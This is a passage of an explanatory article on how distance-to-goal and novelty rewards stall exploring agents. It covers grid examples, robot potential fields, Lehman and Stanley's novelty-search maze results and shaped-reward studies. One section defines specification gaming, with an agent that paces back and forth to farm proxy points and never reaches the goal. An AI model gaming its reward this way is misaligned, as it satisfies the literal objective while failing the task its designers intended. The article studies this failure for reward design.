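# How novelty rewards and distance-to-goal rewards can stall exploring agents

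## Exploring agents and the stand-ins for progress they follow

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. An action might be pressing a button in a game, turning a robot's wheels, or, for a language model, writing text or calling a tool. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward. A state is a description of the situation complete enough to predict what each action will lead to. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward over the long run.

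Many tasks come in episodes, separate attempts that start over after a win, a loss or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, and the third by γ². If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the twelfth step from now adds 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, to the return. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that discounting keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends and puts more weight on early rewards, which generally gets the agent to its goals sooner. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic, meaning that only the next reward affects its choice.

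An agent explores to find rewarding actions that it can then repeat. A common method, ε-greedy, has the agent take the action that looks best so far on most steps and a random action on a small fraction ε of them. This is enough when rewards are frequent, but it breaks down when they are sparse, meaning they come only once the task, or a large step of it, is complete. *Dynamic Subgoal-based Exploration via Bayesian Optimization* (2019) explains that when an agent is searching for a goal, most states give zero reward, so the agent explores at random and learns nothing until it first reaches the goal by chance. If the route is long and specific, that may not happen in any reasonable time. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the agent may also settle into familiar behaviour that earns nothing.

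Language models trained by reinforcement learning face the same difficulty. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that typically only the final answer earns a reward, so the model has to produce a rare, coherent, many-step success before learning can properly begin. Some training methods sample several attempts, k, at each task. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) notes that in one group of these methods, at least one of the k attempts must succeed to provide a learning signal. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and k is 16, about one batch of attempts in 625 provides a learning signal.

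Designers add a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the agent pursues or steers by in place of the task itself. It may be closeness to a goal, or a novelty reward, which rewards the agent for states, screens or behaviours unlike those it has met before. Adding intermediate rewards like these to make a task easier to learn is called reward shaping. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) observe in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that even the best general-purpose exploration must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once, which is impractical in a large environment. Reward shaping can reduce the search by giving the agent a hint. In their example, an agent in the middle of a maze explores nearly all of it without a hint, but with a good one it can ignore the half that does not contain the goal.

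Their proof of the benefit requires the designer to guess the value of each state, meaning the return that the best policy would collect from there. The true value can be at most a fixed multiple of the guess. The algorithm uses the guess to scale a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the bonus shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of tries. The guess therefore affects what the agent explores first, but its influence fades with repeated visits. Gupta and colleagues note that much practical work has no explicit exploration bonus and relies on the shaped reward instead. In such a system the influence doesn't fade, and if the guess is wrong at some point on the way, the agent can stall there. A stalled agent keeps acting but never makes further progress on the task, often while its proxy is still rising or at a local peak.

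### One grid and two distances

An agent can stall even on a small grid. Suppose it starts at (0,0) and has to reach (4,0), moving one square up, down, left or right at a time. A wall fills the column x = 2 from y = −3 to y = 3, so the agent has to go around one end, and the shortest route takes 12 moves. If the only reward is at the goal and the agent picks directions at random, it has about a one in 336,000 chance of reaching the goal within 12 moves, because only 50 of the 4¹² possible sequences get there. (All calculations for this grid are the author's own.)

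A designer who knows where the goal is will want to reward the agent for being close to it. The easiest measure is straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which ignores walls. Shortest-path (geodesic) distance is the fewest moves the agent needs to reach the goal, going around walls. Here are both distances for each square on one of the shortest routes.

| Square | Straight-line distance | Shortest-path distance |
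| --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) start | 4.00 | 12 |
| (1,0) | 3.00 | 11 |
| (1,1) | 3.16 | 10 |
| (1,2) | 3.61 | 9 |
| (1,3) | 4.24 | 8 |
| (1,4) | 5.00 | 7 |
| (2,4) | 4.47 | 6 |
| (3,4) | 4.12 | 5 |
| (3,3) | 3.16 | 4 |
| (3,2) | 2.24 | 3 |
| (3,1) | 1.41 | 2 |
| (3,0) | 1.00 | 1 |
| (4,0) goal | 0.00 | 0 |

The first move lowers both numbers and puts the agent at (1,0), facing the wall. From there, moving up or down raises the straight-line distance to 3.16, moving left raises it to 4, and the wall blocks the move right. An agent that only makes moves that reduce straight-line distance stops here, at distance 3, with 11 moves still to go. Every way round the wall passes through (1,4), (1,−4) or a square further out in the same column, so the agent has to let the distance rise to at least 5. A detour is a stretch like this, where the agent must move away from the goal in order to reach it.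 From (1,0), it takes eight moves to bring the straight-line distance below 3.

Standing at (1,0) is a local optimum, meaning that no small change in behaviour improves on it, although a larger change would. The objective that produces it is deceptive because its local improvements lead away from its best solution. *Go-Explore* (2019), which introduced an algorithm for such problems, classes both sparse and deceptive rewards as "hard exploration" and warns that adding a sensible-looking objective can make a merely sparse problem deceptive. This happened on the grid. The original reward, given at the goal, provided the agent with no information on most squares. The added reward guides it correctly on the first move but misleads it on the next four.

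The myopic agent, with γ = 0, stops at (1,0), but other learners with the same reward may not. A far-sighted agent could learn that the losses between (1,1) and (1,4) are worth taking, but only after it has walked round the wall once. Its chance of learning this therefore depends on how likely its exploration is to take it round.

Shortest-path distance would solve the problem, since it falls by one at every step of the route. But *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out that rewarding an agent correctly for approaching its goal requires computing the shortest path, which is the same as solving the navigation problem. This is quick on a grid with a known wall, but in a game or building that nobody has mapped for the agent, the designer has at most the straight-line distance.

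### How strong the pull has to be

If the agent does not follow the distance signal too strictly, random moves will eventually carry it past the end of the wall. But even a weak pull from the signal makes this take far longer, provided that the pull always points the same way.

Suppose the agent slides up and down the near side of the wall. On each step it moves toward the centre of the wall, where straight-line distance is smallest, with probability 0.6, and outward with probability 0.4. At the centre, every step leads outward. This bias is mild, equivalent to following the distance signal on one step in five and tossing a coin on the other four. How many steps does the agent need, on average, to get past an edge L squares from the centre?

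The derivation is short (and again the author's own calculation). Write h(k) for the expected number of steps it takes to get from k squares off centre to k + 1. At the centre, h(0) = 1. Anywhere else the agent spends one step, and with probability 0.6 that step takes it back to k − 1, from where it needs h(k − 1) steps to return to k and then another h(k) to get ahead. So

h(k) = 1 + 0.6 × [h(k − 1) + h(k)], which rearranges to h(k) = 2.5 + 1.5 × h(k − 1).

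The solution is h(k) = 6 × 1.5^k − 5. The first values are 1, 4, 8.5 and 15.25, so each further square costs more than the one before by a growing margin. Adding them up from k = 0 to k = L − 1 gives the expected time to clear the edge:

12 × (1.5^L − 1) − 5L.

If the agent moves inward and outward with equal probability, the same argument gives h(k) = 2k + 1, and the sum is L².

| Squares to the edge (L) | Expected steps, pull of 0.6 to 0.4 | Expected steps, no pull |
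| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (the wall on the grid) | about 29 | 16 |
| 10 | about 630 | 100 |
| 20 | about 39,800 | 400 |

On the small wall, where the edge is four squares away, the pull less than doubles the average time, so a designer who tested the reward there would see nothing wrong. At 20 squares, the pull multiplies the time by about 100. Doubling the distance from 10 squares to 20 multiplies the steps by 63 with the pull, compared with four without it. The base of the exponential, 1.5, is the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, so a stronger pull is far worse. At 0.9 to 0.1, even the four-square edge takes 1,840 steps on average.

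This is easier to see with episodes, because each new one returns the agent to the start. With episodes of 1,000 steps and an edge 20 squares away, an agent with no pull gets around the edge in more than 90 percent of episodes, while an agent with the 0.6 to 0.4 pull does so in about 2 percent. The training record of the agent with the pull would show it moving constantly and staying fairly close to the goal by its own measure, but almost never reaching it.

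Unlike a real agent, the one in this model does not learn or remember, so the table should not serve as a forecast for any actual system. It does show that a little randomness is not a general fix for a misleading distance reward, because the time to escape grows exponentially with the length of the detour.

### A key and a locked door

An agent may also have to move away from the goal to fetch something it needs. Suppose the wall runs across the whole room, with a locked door at (2,0). The key is at (−3,0), on the opposite side of the start from the goal. The shortest solution takes ten moves: three left to the key, three back to the start, and four right through the door to the goal. At the key, the agent is 7 squares from the goal, compared with 4 at the start.

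The key is a case of preparation, something the agent must obtain or become before the direct way opens. On the detour round the wall, each square has a correct next move, and a good enough signal could score the squares to favour that move every time. With the key, the correct move from (0,0) is left before the agent has it and right afterwards. The signal would have to score (−1,0) better than (1,0) at first and then reverse the order, which no fixed signal based on position alone can do. This applies to shortest-path distance too, if the designer computes it on a map of the squares and treats the door as open.

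Exploring along the wall does not help either, because the wall has no edge to go around. An agent that tries to reduce its straight-line distance to the goal walks to (1,0) and stays at the door.

Including the key in the state fixes the distance reward. The square (0,0) then becomes two states, one without the key and 10 moves from the goal, the other with the key and 4 moves from it. Shortest-path distance over position and key together again falls at every step of the route. The same change would fix a novelty reward. If the agent earns a bonus for each new square, it earns one on each of the three squares out to the key but none on the walk back, because it has already visited those squares. If "square with key" counts as different from "square without key", the agent earns bonuses on the walk back too.

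All this assumes the designer knows that the key matters. A key is also the easy case, because the agent either has it or doesn't. When the agent must instead learn a skill or strengthen a party of fighters, there is no single place to get what it needs and no single moment when the direct route opens.

### Potential fields in robotics

Roboticists faced the wall problem with robot arms in the 1980s. At the time, a high-level planner computed a safe path and a low-level controller carried it out. The robot could therefore react to obstacles only as fast as the planner ran, which was generally several orders of magnitude slower than the robot could respond. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, moved collision avoidance into the low-level controller. In his scheme, the robot moves through an artificial force field in which the goal attracts it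 and obstacles repel it.

The field comes from a potential, a number assigned to each position. One part of the potential grows with the square of the distance to the goal. The other part depends on the distance ρ to an obstacle's surface. It equals ½η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)², where η is a constant, when the robot is within the obstacle's range of influence ρ₀, and zero outside that range. It rises without limit as the robot nears the surface. The robot moves downhill on the combined potential. Khatib used the method and a camera to make a PUMA 560 arm avoid moving obstacles in real time, which the planners of the day were too slow to do.

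Khatib acknowledged in the same paper that in a cluttered environment the forces can cancel at a local minimum, leaving the robot in a stable position short of its goal. He attributed this to the approach's local perspective and thought that special procedures for escaping such minima would not be enough for complex tasks. He considered it more promising to have a high-level planner set intermediate goals and a force field move the robot from one to the next.

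This method handles the grid's wall badly because the wall is flat. Suppose a robot is at the point on the centre line where the wall's push balances the goal's pull. If it is nudged upward, the wall still pushes it horizontally, but the goal now pulls it slightly downward, so it slides back to the centre. A round post would instead push the robot outward along the post's radius, so a robot nudged upward would also be pushed upward. If the goal is straight behind the post, this push is stronger than the pull back, and the robot moves off to one side and gets past. *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles* (Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro, 2016) derives general conditions to much the same effect. In qualitative terms, artificial potentials succeed when the obstacles are not too flat and the goal's own potential is not too stretched in one direction, or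 when the goal is not close to an obstacle's border.

The best-known critique came from two University of Michigan engineers who had built a system of this kind and then abandoned it. In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Koren and Borenstein (1991) ran their tests on CARMEL, a 125-kilogram robot with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. They switched off its ultrasonic sensors and entered the obstacles into its internal map by hand, so that noise could not explain the results. They list four problems that they regard as inherent in the method. The robot can get trapped at a local minimum, for instance when it runs into a U-shaped obstacle. It may also fail to pass between two closely spaced obstacles, such as door posts, because their repulsive forces add up to one that points straight away from the opening. The other two problems are oscillation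 near obstacles and oscillation in narrow corridors.

This paper treats traps as a manageable problem, although people often cite it for them. Rules of thumb could get the robot out, but the resulting path was poor. The paper prefers to have the local controller monitor the robot's path and call a global planner whenever it detects a trap. The decision to abandon potential fields altogether came largely from the oscillation, which appeared at speed and which slow robots and simulations had concealed. The paper is good evidence that local minima stop real robots, but weaker evidence that they are insurmountable, at least for a robot that can detect a trap and call a planner.

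Others tried to build potentials without traps. Rimon and Koditschek (1992), in *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions*, introduced the navigation function, which guarantees that the robot reaches its destination without collision from almost every starting position. LaValle (2020), in *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek*, defines it by four conditions. The function must be smooth. Within the region connected to the goal, its only local minimum must be at the goal. It must reach the same maximum value on all obstacle boundaries. Its critical points, where the slope is zero, must be nondegenerate, so that each is clearly a minimum, a maximum or a saddle.

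The word "almost" is needed because a navigation function in a space with obstacles must have critical points other than the goal, though hardly any starting positions lead to them. Shortest-path distance on the grid has a roughly similar point at (1,0), where up and down are equally good and an agent that could not break the tie would stay where it was. Any small disturbance there breaks the tie, whereas an agent disturbed at the straight-line minimum just returns to it.

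The guarantee is strong, but it depends on knowing the environment. The 1992 paper describes a navigation function as encoding complete information about the free space and the goal. The formula also has a parameter to tune. *Navigation of a Quadratic Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles* (2019) reports that the potential works when this parameter is large enough and the obstacles' shapes meet certain restrictions. If the shapes don't meet them, a local minimum can appear on the side of the obstacle opposite the target, which is where the grid agent gets stuck. Harmonic functions can also rid a potential of local minima, but *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* likewise starts from a known environment. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) still describes local minima as an ever-present danger for robots that react only to what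 is near them and follow the slope. An exploring agent is in a similar position, since it explores because it lacks a map.

### Three ways to misreport progress

Proxies fail for different reasons, and it helps to keep three of them apart, because what cures one can make another worse.

The behaviour that earns the most proxy reward may not solve the task. Suppose that, in the earlier grid with the open-ended wall, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each square it visits for the first time in an episode, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal. The best policy under this reward is to visit the goal last, or never if the grid is large enough to fill the episode. A more capable agent would avoid the goal more reliably, so better learning does not help. Much of what is called specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome,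 has this form.

A reward can also have its maximum in the right place but still lead the agent to a point where it stalls. Straight-line distance is zero only at the goal, so it correctly specifies what the agent should achieve, but an agent that reduces it at every step gets stuck at (1,0). *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, 2019) describes this failure in learning agents, in which simple distance-to-goal rewards often leave learning open to local optima. The objective would rank the full route above stopping at (1,0) if the search found that route.

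A proxy can also give rewards that never run out. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each move that brings it closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. It can then pace between (0,0) and (1,0), earning a point every second move. If the episode lasts at least 17 moves, this earns more than the whole route to the goal. A reward for unpredictable events has the same defect wherever the environment contains something truly random, such as a coin toss, because experience never makes it predictable. A bonus for new squares on a finite grid does run out, and then it no longer delays the agent.

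The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. In a long enough episode, pacing back and forth is also a maximum in the wrong place. A designer could tell the cases apart by watching whether the agent eventually gets free, which happens when the reward runs out but not when it continues.

When a solution is already known, a designer can tell a bad maximum from a bad slope by scoring both that solution and the agent's behavior under the proxy. If the proxy is the distance left at the end of the episode, where lower is better, the route round the wall scores 0 and the agent at (1,0) scores 3. The proxy ranks the two correctly, so the fault lies in the search, and more exploration or a better starting point could fix it. If the proxy is the reward for new squares, the 12-move route earns 12, but a long tour of the grid earns more. A stronger search would only find longer tours, so the designer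 has to change the reward.

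## Robots in a deceptive maze: selecting for distance and for novelty

Scoring agents by their straight-line distance to the goal can stall a whole population as easily as a single agent. A much-cited demonstration comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program scores many candidate solutions for fitness and makes new candidates by copying the high scorers with small random changes, called mutations. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) evolved controllers for a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze. They selected the robots that finished closest to the goal in some runs and the robots that finished somewhere new in others. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the full account, with many further tests and a second task in which a robot has to walk.

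The maze robot has six rangefinders, which measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and four compass-like sensors that show roughly which way the goal lies. A neural network uses these readings to control how the robot turns and drives. The network does not learn during a run. The run ends after 400 time steps, and the robot has solved the maze if it is then within five units of the goal.

The networks come from NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that starts with very small networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation. NEAT also groups similar networks into species and reduces competition between the species, so that new structures have time to improve. The population held 250 networks, and each run tested up to 250,000 networks.

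When Lehman and Stanley selected for distance, a robot's fitness was 300 − d, where d is the straight-line distance from its final position to the goal. (The 300 only keeps the number positive.) A robot that finishes at the goal has solved the task and gets the highest score, 300, but dead ends that run towards the goal and stop short of it cause trouble.

Of the two maps, the medium one requires a robot to weave part of the way along a harder path before it finishes closer to the goal than it would in a dead end. On the hard map, the route passes through areas of much lower fitness, and a dead end lies just below the goal. If a network drives its robot into that dead end, a mutated copy that turns onto the real route but gets only halfway finishes further from the goal than its parent and is less likely to reproduce. A copy that completed the route would beat them both, but a single mutation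 will rarely achieve that much. The population therefore stalls in the dead end, through the same kind of deception as on the grid.

### Scoring a robot by its novelty

Novelty search leaves NEAT as it is and replaces only the fitness function. It scores each robot as follows.

1. The program records a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that summarise what the robot did. In the maze, these are the two coordinates of its final position.
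2. It measures how far this descriptor is from those of the current population and from those in an archive of earlier robots.
3. It averages the distances to the k nearest descriptors. The result is the robot's novelty, ρ.
4. If ρ is above a threshold, the descriptor enters the archive permanently.

In symbols, with x for the robot's descriptor and μ₁ to μₖ for its k nearest neighbours,

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k.

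NEAT then breeds from the robots with the highest ρ, just as it would from those with the highest fitness. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. Their archive threshold started at 3.0, fell by 5 percent whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and rose by 20 percent when more than four robots entered the archive in that time. The archive stops the search from going back to places that earlier robots reached, even after those robots have left the population.

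In this experiment, a robot's novelty reward depends on how its finished run compares with other robots' runs. A robot that explores an unexplored part of the maze but then returns to a corner where many others have finished receives almost no reward for exploring.

The two scores treat the same robots differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose the goal is at (30,170), k is 3, and earlier robots finished at nine places. Three are in a dead end, at (30,149), (32,150) and (27,150); three are near the start, at (30,48), (34,50) and (30,44); and three are in a distant corridor, at (150,50), (110,50) and (110,80). Three new robots now finish their runs.

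| Where the robot stops | Distance to goal | Fitness | Distances to 3 nearest | Novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dead end, (30,150) | 20 | 280 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| Near the start, (30,50) | 120 | 180 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |
| Distant corridor, (150,80) | 150 | 150 | 30, 40, 50 | 40 |

Fitness ranks the robot in the dead end first and the one in the corridor last, and novelty reverses the order. (The 2011 paper squares the distances, which gives novelties of about 4.7, 18.7 and 1,667 and the same ranking.)

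The corridor robot's advantage does not last, because its final position is now in the archive. Suppose two of its descendants finish 1 and 2 units from (150,80). The next robot to stop at exactly that point has neighbours 0, 1 and 2 units away, so its novelty is 1, lower than the dead-end robot's score in the table. Only robots that finish somewhere else still score well. Fitness in the dead end, by contrast, stays at 280 however many robots finish there.

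### Results in the maze

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each map. As a control, they gave robots random scores, so that selection did not depend on behaviour.

| Map | Selection | Runs solved | Mean evaluations to a solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Distance | 40 of 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Random | 21 of 40 | not given |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 of 40 | 35,109 (solved runs) |
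| Hard | Distance | 3 of 40 | not given |
| Hard | Random | 4 of 40 | not given |

On the medium map, selecting for distance is clearly better than selecting at random, but takes about three times as many evaluations as selecting for novelty. On the hard map, where a robot's fitness has to fall further along the route, it is no better than random selection. The size of this drop mattered much as the length of the wall did on the grid. Two maps are too few to show how quickly selecting for distance becomes less useful as the drop gets larger.

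The comparison is fair because NEAT had the same settings throughout and both scores depend only on where the robot finished. NEAT also uses species to keep its population varied, so the distance runs did not fail for lack of such a mechanism. Plots of typical runs also fit the explanation. Final positions clustered around the dead ends when robots were selected for distance, whereas novelty search spread them fairly evenly over the maze.

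The exact failure rate of the distance runs is less certain than the gap between them and the novelty runs. The 2011 paper reports three solved distance runs on the hard map in one passage and four in a later one. Velez and Clune, in *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, repeated the experiment in 2014 and needed 306 distance runs to get 50 that solved the hard maze, or about 16 percent. Their runs could last up to 500,000 evaluations, twice the original limit, which may explain some of the difference. Results also varied widely between runs. On the medium map, the standard deviation for novelty search was 20,447 evaluations, larger than the mean.

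### A robot that has to walk

A maze with a dead end next to the goal puts distance-based selection at a disadvantage, so Lehman and Stanley also tried a standard problem, in which a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to get as far as possible from where it started. Its network had two inputs, which showed whether each foot was touching the ground, and controlled six joint movements. Fitness was the square of the distance travelled.

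Nearly all early controllers fell over, so the best early scores went to robots that covered the most distance as they fell. A leg swing that might have developed into a gait got no reward if it made the robot fall sooner. Novelty search compared robots by the position of their centre of mass at each second of the run.

In 50 runs of each method, robots selected for novelty travelled 4.04 metres on average, and those selected for distance travelled 2.88. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 for the best from distance selection. More than 40 percent of the distance runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps, while 80 percent of the novelty runs produced a repeating gait.

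The gap is smaller than on the hard map, and the comparison is less controlled because the descriptor included the course of the walk, while the fitness function used only its start and end. Lehman and Stanley argue that adding the intermediate positions to the fitness function would have favoured a particular style of walking. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra information.

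### The stepping-stone argument

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) builds a general argument on such results. Fitness functions usually score a candidate by how close or similar it is to the goal, and selection discards the low scorers. But the steps that lead to a goal often don't resemble it. Humans look little like their flatworm ancestors. Someone caught in a Chinese finger trap has to push their fingers together, which seems to tighten the trap, before they can pull them out. Where this is true of a task, selection by fitness discards the "stepping stones" from which a solution could have developed.

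Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be a clear example of deception. For broader evidence they turn to Picbreeder, a website where users evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like, and can start from pictures that others have published. Users found images of cars, faces and butterflies, and in most cases the immediate ancestors of these images looked like something else. People who set out to evolve a particular kind of image often failed. The chapter also reports that when researchers used finished Picbreeder images as targets, the same algorithm could not evolve them again effectively.

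This is good evidence that stepping stones need not resemble the result, at least for pictures. It is weaker evidence for selecting by novelty instead of closeness to the goal. Picbreeder's users chose pictures they liked, and their taste may have led them to promising images that selecting by the distance between descriptors would not have favored.

Lehman and Stanley also argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder its stepping stones are to foresee. If designers could foresee them, they could reward each one in turn, as people do when they train a system on a series of graded tasks. But Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. By that standard nearly every hard problem is deceptive, including one in which fitness is flat and gives the search no direction. This makes the claim that ambitious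 goals are deceptive almost true by definition. The stronger claim, that the fitness function leads the search away from the solution, needs evidence for each task. The hard map provides that evidence for the maze, and the falling robots make the claim plausible for walking.

Novelty search keeps whatever is different, including the stepping stones to a solution, so nobody has to identify them in advance. It also keeps many behaviours that lead nowhere, so the argument for it also assumes that the task allows only a manageable number of different behaviours. In a maze, a great many networks end up in the same corner, and novelty search counts them all as one behaviour. Once robots have run into all the nearby walls, a robot can finish somewhere new only by avoiding a wall.

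Lehman and Stanley tested this premise by removing two walls of the hard map, so that robots could drive out into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and selecting for distance solved it in 2, which was not a significant difference. Opening the maze didn't make distance any more useful, but it took away nearly all the benefit of novelty, because a robot could now reach a new final position just by leaving at a slightly different angle, which takes no skill at getting around walls.

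Critics have called novelty search a random or exhaustive search under another name. Velez and Clune tested this by putting 50 networks that had solved the hard maze under novelty search into a new, larger maze. Before any further evolution, these networks covered more of the new maze than untrained ones. They then placed a goal at each of 14 positions in turn and resumed novelty search. Searches starting from the experienced networks reached the goal significantly sooner at ten of the positions. Networks from the successful distance runs did about equally well. A search that merely listed final positions would not produce skills that transfer to another maze. However, all the networks came from successful runs in an enclosed maze, so the test does not address the concern about open spaces.

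### How much depends on the descriptor

A robot's final position is an unusually good behaviour descriptor for the maze because the task is to end up in a certain place. Reaching the goal is therefore one of the behaviours the search is designed to find. If the search keeps spreading robots over every place they can reach, one will eventually stop at the goal.

The search would work less well in the room with the key and the locked door. A robot that fetched the key and returned to the door would finish in the same position as one that drove straight there, so the search would score them equally, even though only the robot with the key could go further.

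Lehman and Stanley tried several other descriptors on the enclosed hard map. Recording the robot's position at 200 moments instead of one, which makes a descriptor of 400 numbers, did not significantly reduce performance. When they recorded only which cell of a four-by-four grid the robot stopped in, novelty search still found solutions, though it needed 117,107 evaluations on average. Performance dropped sharply only when the descriptor was fitness itself, the robot's distance to the goal. The search then solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs. With this descriptor, all robots on a circle around the goal count as the same, so once some robots have filled the dead end, a robot at the same distance in a useful corridor no longer counts as new.

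In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) explain such results by the prospects of a network's descendants, which they define as the probability that a descendant will have a given fitness after a given number of generations of mutation. In their account, a good descriptor treats two networks as the same only if their descendants have similar prospects.

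They tested the idea on a 100-by-100 grid, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. First they treated each square as identical to its mirror image across the diagonal from start to goal. Mirror squares are equally far from the goal, so this removed duplicates without losing useful information, and the mean number of evaluations fell from 63,440 to 27,427. They then folded the grid along the other diagonal instead. This left as many distinct behaviours as the first fold, but it paired squares near the start with squares near the goal, and the starting corner with the goal itself. Only 6 of 70 runs found the goal, which shows that reducing the number of behaviours does not help by itself.

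In real mazes, it is harder to predict which descriptor will work best. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared the final position alone with a descriptor of eight positions, one for every 50 time steps. The final position did better on the medium map, and there was no significant difference on the hard map. On a third map, a star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors, the final position did substantially worse. They suspect that many robots got stuck in the same corridors after taking different routes, and that the route affected what their descendants could do. If so, final position is not always the best descriptor, even when the task is to reach a place.

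They conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem, and they find it ironic that a method meant to do without fitness depends on knowing what affects it. This is a fair objection to any claim that novelty search needs no guidance. But they also point out that the designer has to know only which features of behaviour affect fitness, not how. In the hard maze, the designer needs to know only that position matters, whereas repairing the distance reward would require knowing the way through.

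The robots' compass sensors point towards the goal in every run, whether selection is for distance or for novelty. The program also checks each robot against the five-unit criterion to determine when to stop. This check does not affect selection, so it does not explain why novelty search gets past the dead end, but it does limit the method to tasks where someone can recognise a solution. Novelty search also gives a robot no extra score for being at the goal, so continuing the search would not select for improvements to that robot.

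### Putting limits and fitness back

Lehman and Stanley warn against reading their results as proof that novelty search is "better", and suggest using fitness to refine the solutions it finds. They report that Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. Selecting for novelty alone found solutions fastest, but selecting for novelty and fitness together found more exact ones.

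For open spaces, Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search, which sets a robot's novelty to zero if it fails some basic requirement. In the maze with two walls missing, the requirement might be to finish inside the original outline. Robots that drove off into the distance would then have no offspring, and the set of useful behaviours would be finite again. Kistemaker and Whiteson describe this as using knowledge of the task to shrink the space, and the designer has to supply that knowledge. Some early robots also have to meet the requirement, because if they all fail, they all score zero and selection has no basis for choosing between them.

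Quality-diversity algorithms look for many different behaviours and for a good example of each. *Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) describes one of the most widely used, MAP-Elites, and uses it as a point of comparison. MAP-Elites divides the space of descriptors into cells and keeps the fittest candidate found so far in each. It then repeatedly picks some of these candidates, mutates them, and stores each new one if its cell is empty or holds a worse candidate.

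Suppose MAP-Elites uses regions of the maze as cells and closeness to the goal as fitness. The three robots in the example would each occupy a separate cell. The robot in the dead end has the highest fitness, but it cannot displace the one in the corridor because MAP-Elites compares fitness only among robots that stopped in the same region. Like novelty search, MAP-Elites depends on its descriptor, which must keep the stepping stones in separate cells.

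Boldi and colleagues question whether a search needs to reward diversity. In their version of the deceptive maze, the robot earns reward at each step for moving closer to the goal. They divided the maze into regions and added up the reward in each one separately, which replaces the usual single score with several objectives. They chose each parent by lexicase selection, which puts the regions in random order, keeps the robots with the best score in the first region, then keeps the best of those in the next, and so on. A robot that makes good progress in one part of the maze can therefore reproduce even if its total is poor. Averaged over ten runs, this method found the best solution faster than MAP-Elites did.

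That result weakens the case for abandoning objectives. Boldi and colleagues rewarded only progress towards the goal, the kind of signal that failed on the hard map, and it worked once they stopped summing it into one number. But they had to split the reward by the robot's position, so their method uses the same knowledge of the task as a position descriptor. MAP-Elites also kept an advantage in non-deceptive tasks, where it generally explored more widely.

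## Distance to the goal as a reward: the circular track and the U-shaped maze

Lehman and Stanley's maze robots did not learn during a run, so the distance score affected them only through selection. In reinforcement learning, the same score slightly changes a single policy after each batch of attempts. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott and three colleagues at Salesforce Research studied how these updates lead to a stall. They started with a task small enough to show where the agent ends up at each stage of training.

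Each of their tasks has a goal g, and an attempt succeeds if it ends within a small distance δ of g. If s is the state in which the attempt ends and d is the distance, the sparse reward is

r = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise.

The shaped reward is

r̃ = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and −d(s, g) otherwise.

In most of the experiments, the agent receives its reward once, at the end of the attempt. The shaped reward requires no extra knowledge of the task, because the test for success already measures the distance to the goal.

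A policy that always reaches the goal is globally optimal under both rewards, because ending at the goal earns 1 and ending anywhere else earns less. But the two rewards can rank imperfect policies differently. Suppose one policy reaches the goal in half its attempts and ends 10 units away in the rest, while another always stops 1 unit short. Their averages are 0.5 and 0 under the sparse reward but −4.5 and −1 under the shaped reward, so the shaped reward favours the policy that never succeeds. This matters because an agent still learning its way round an obstacle will often fail far from the goal.

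### How training strengthens the stall

The smallest task is a warped circular track. The agent sees its position, moves along the track for five steps and is scored on where it stops. At one point the track comes fairly close to the goal and then bends away, so a move in either direction increases the straight-line distance to the goal. When Trott and colleagues trained a policy on the shaped reward, its stopping places clustered tightly around this point. They call this kind of local optimum stable, meaning that further training moves every nearby policy towards it.

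An invented example shows why more training makes the stall worse. Suppose the agent can stop at the start (4 units from the goal), at the near point (2 units away) or on the stretch beyond it (5 units away). Early in training, its behaviour is close to random. It stops at the start in 40 percent of attempts and at each of the other two places in 30 percent, so its average reward is −3.7. Training makes attempts that beat the average more likely and the others less likely. Stopping at the near point beats the average by 1.7, while stopping on the stretch beyond it falls short by 1.3.

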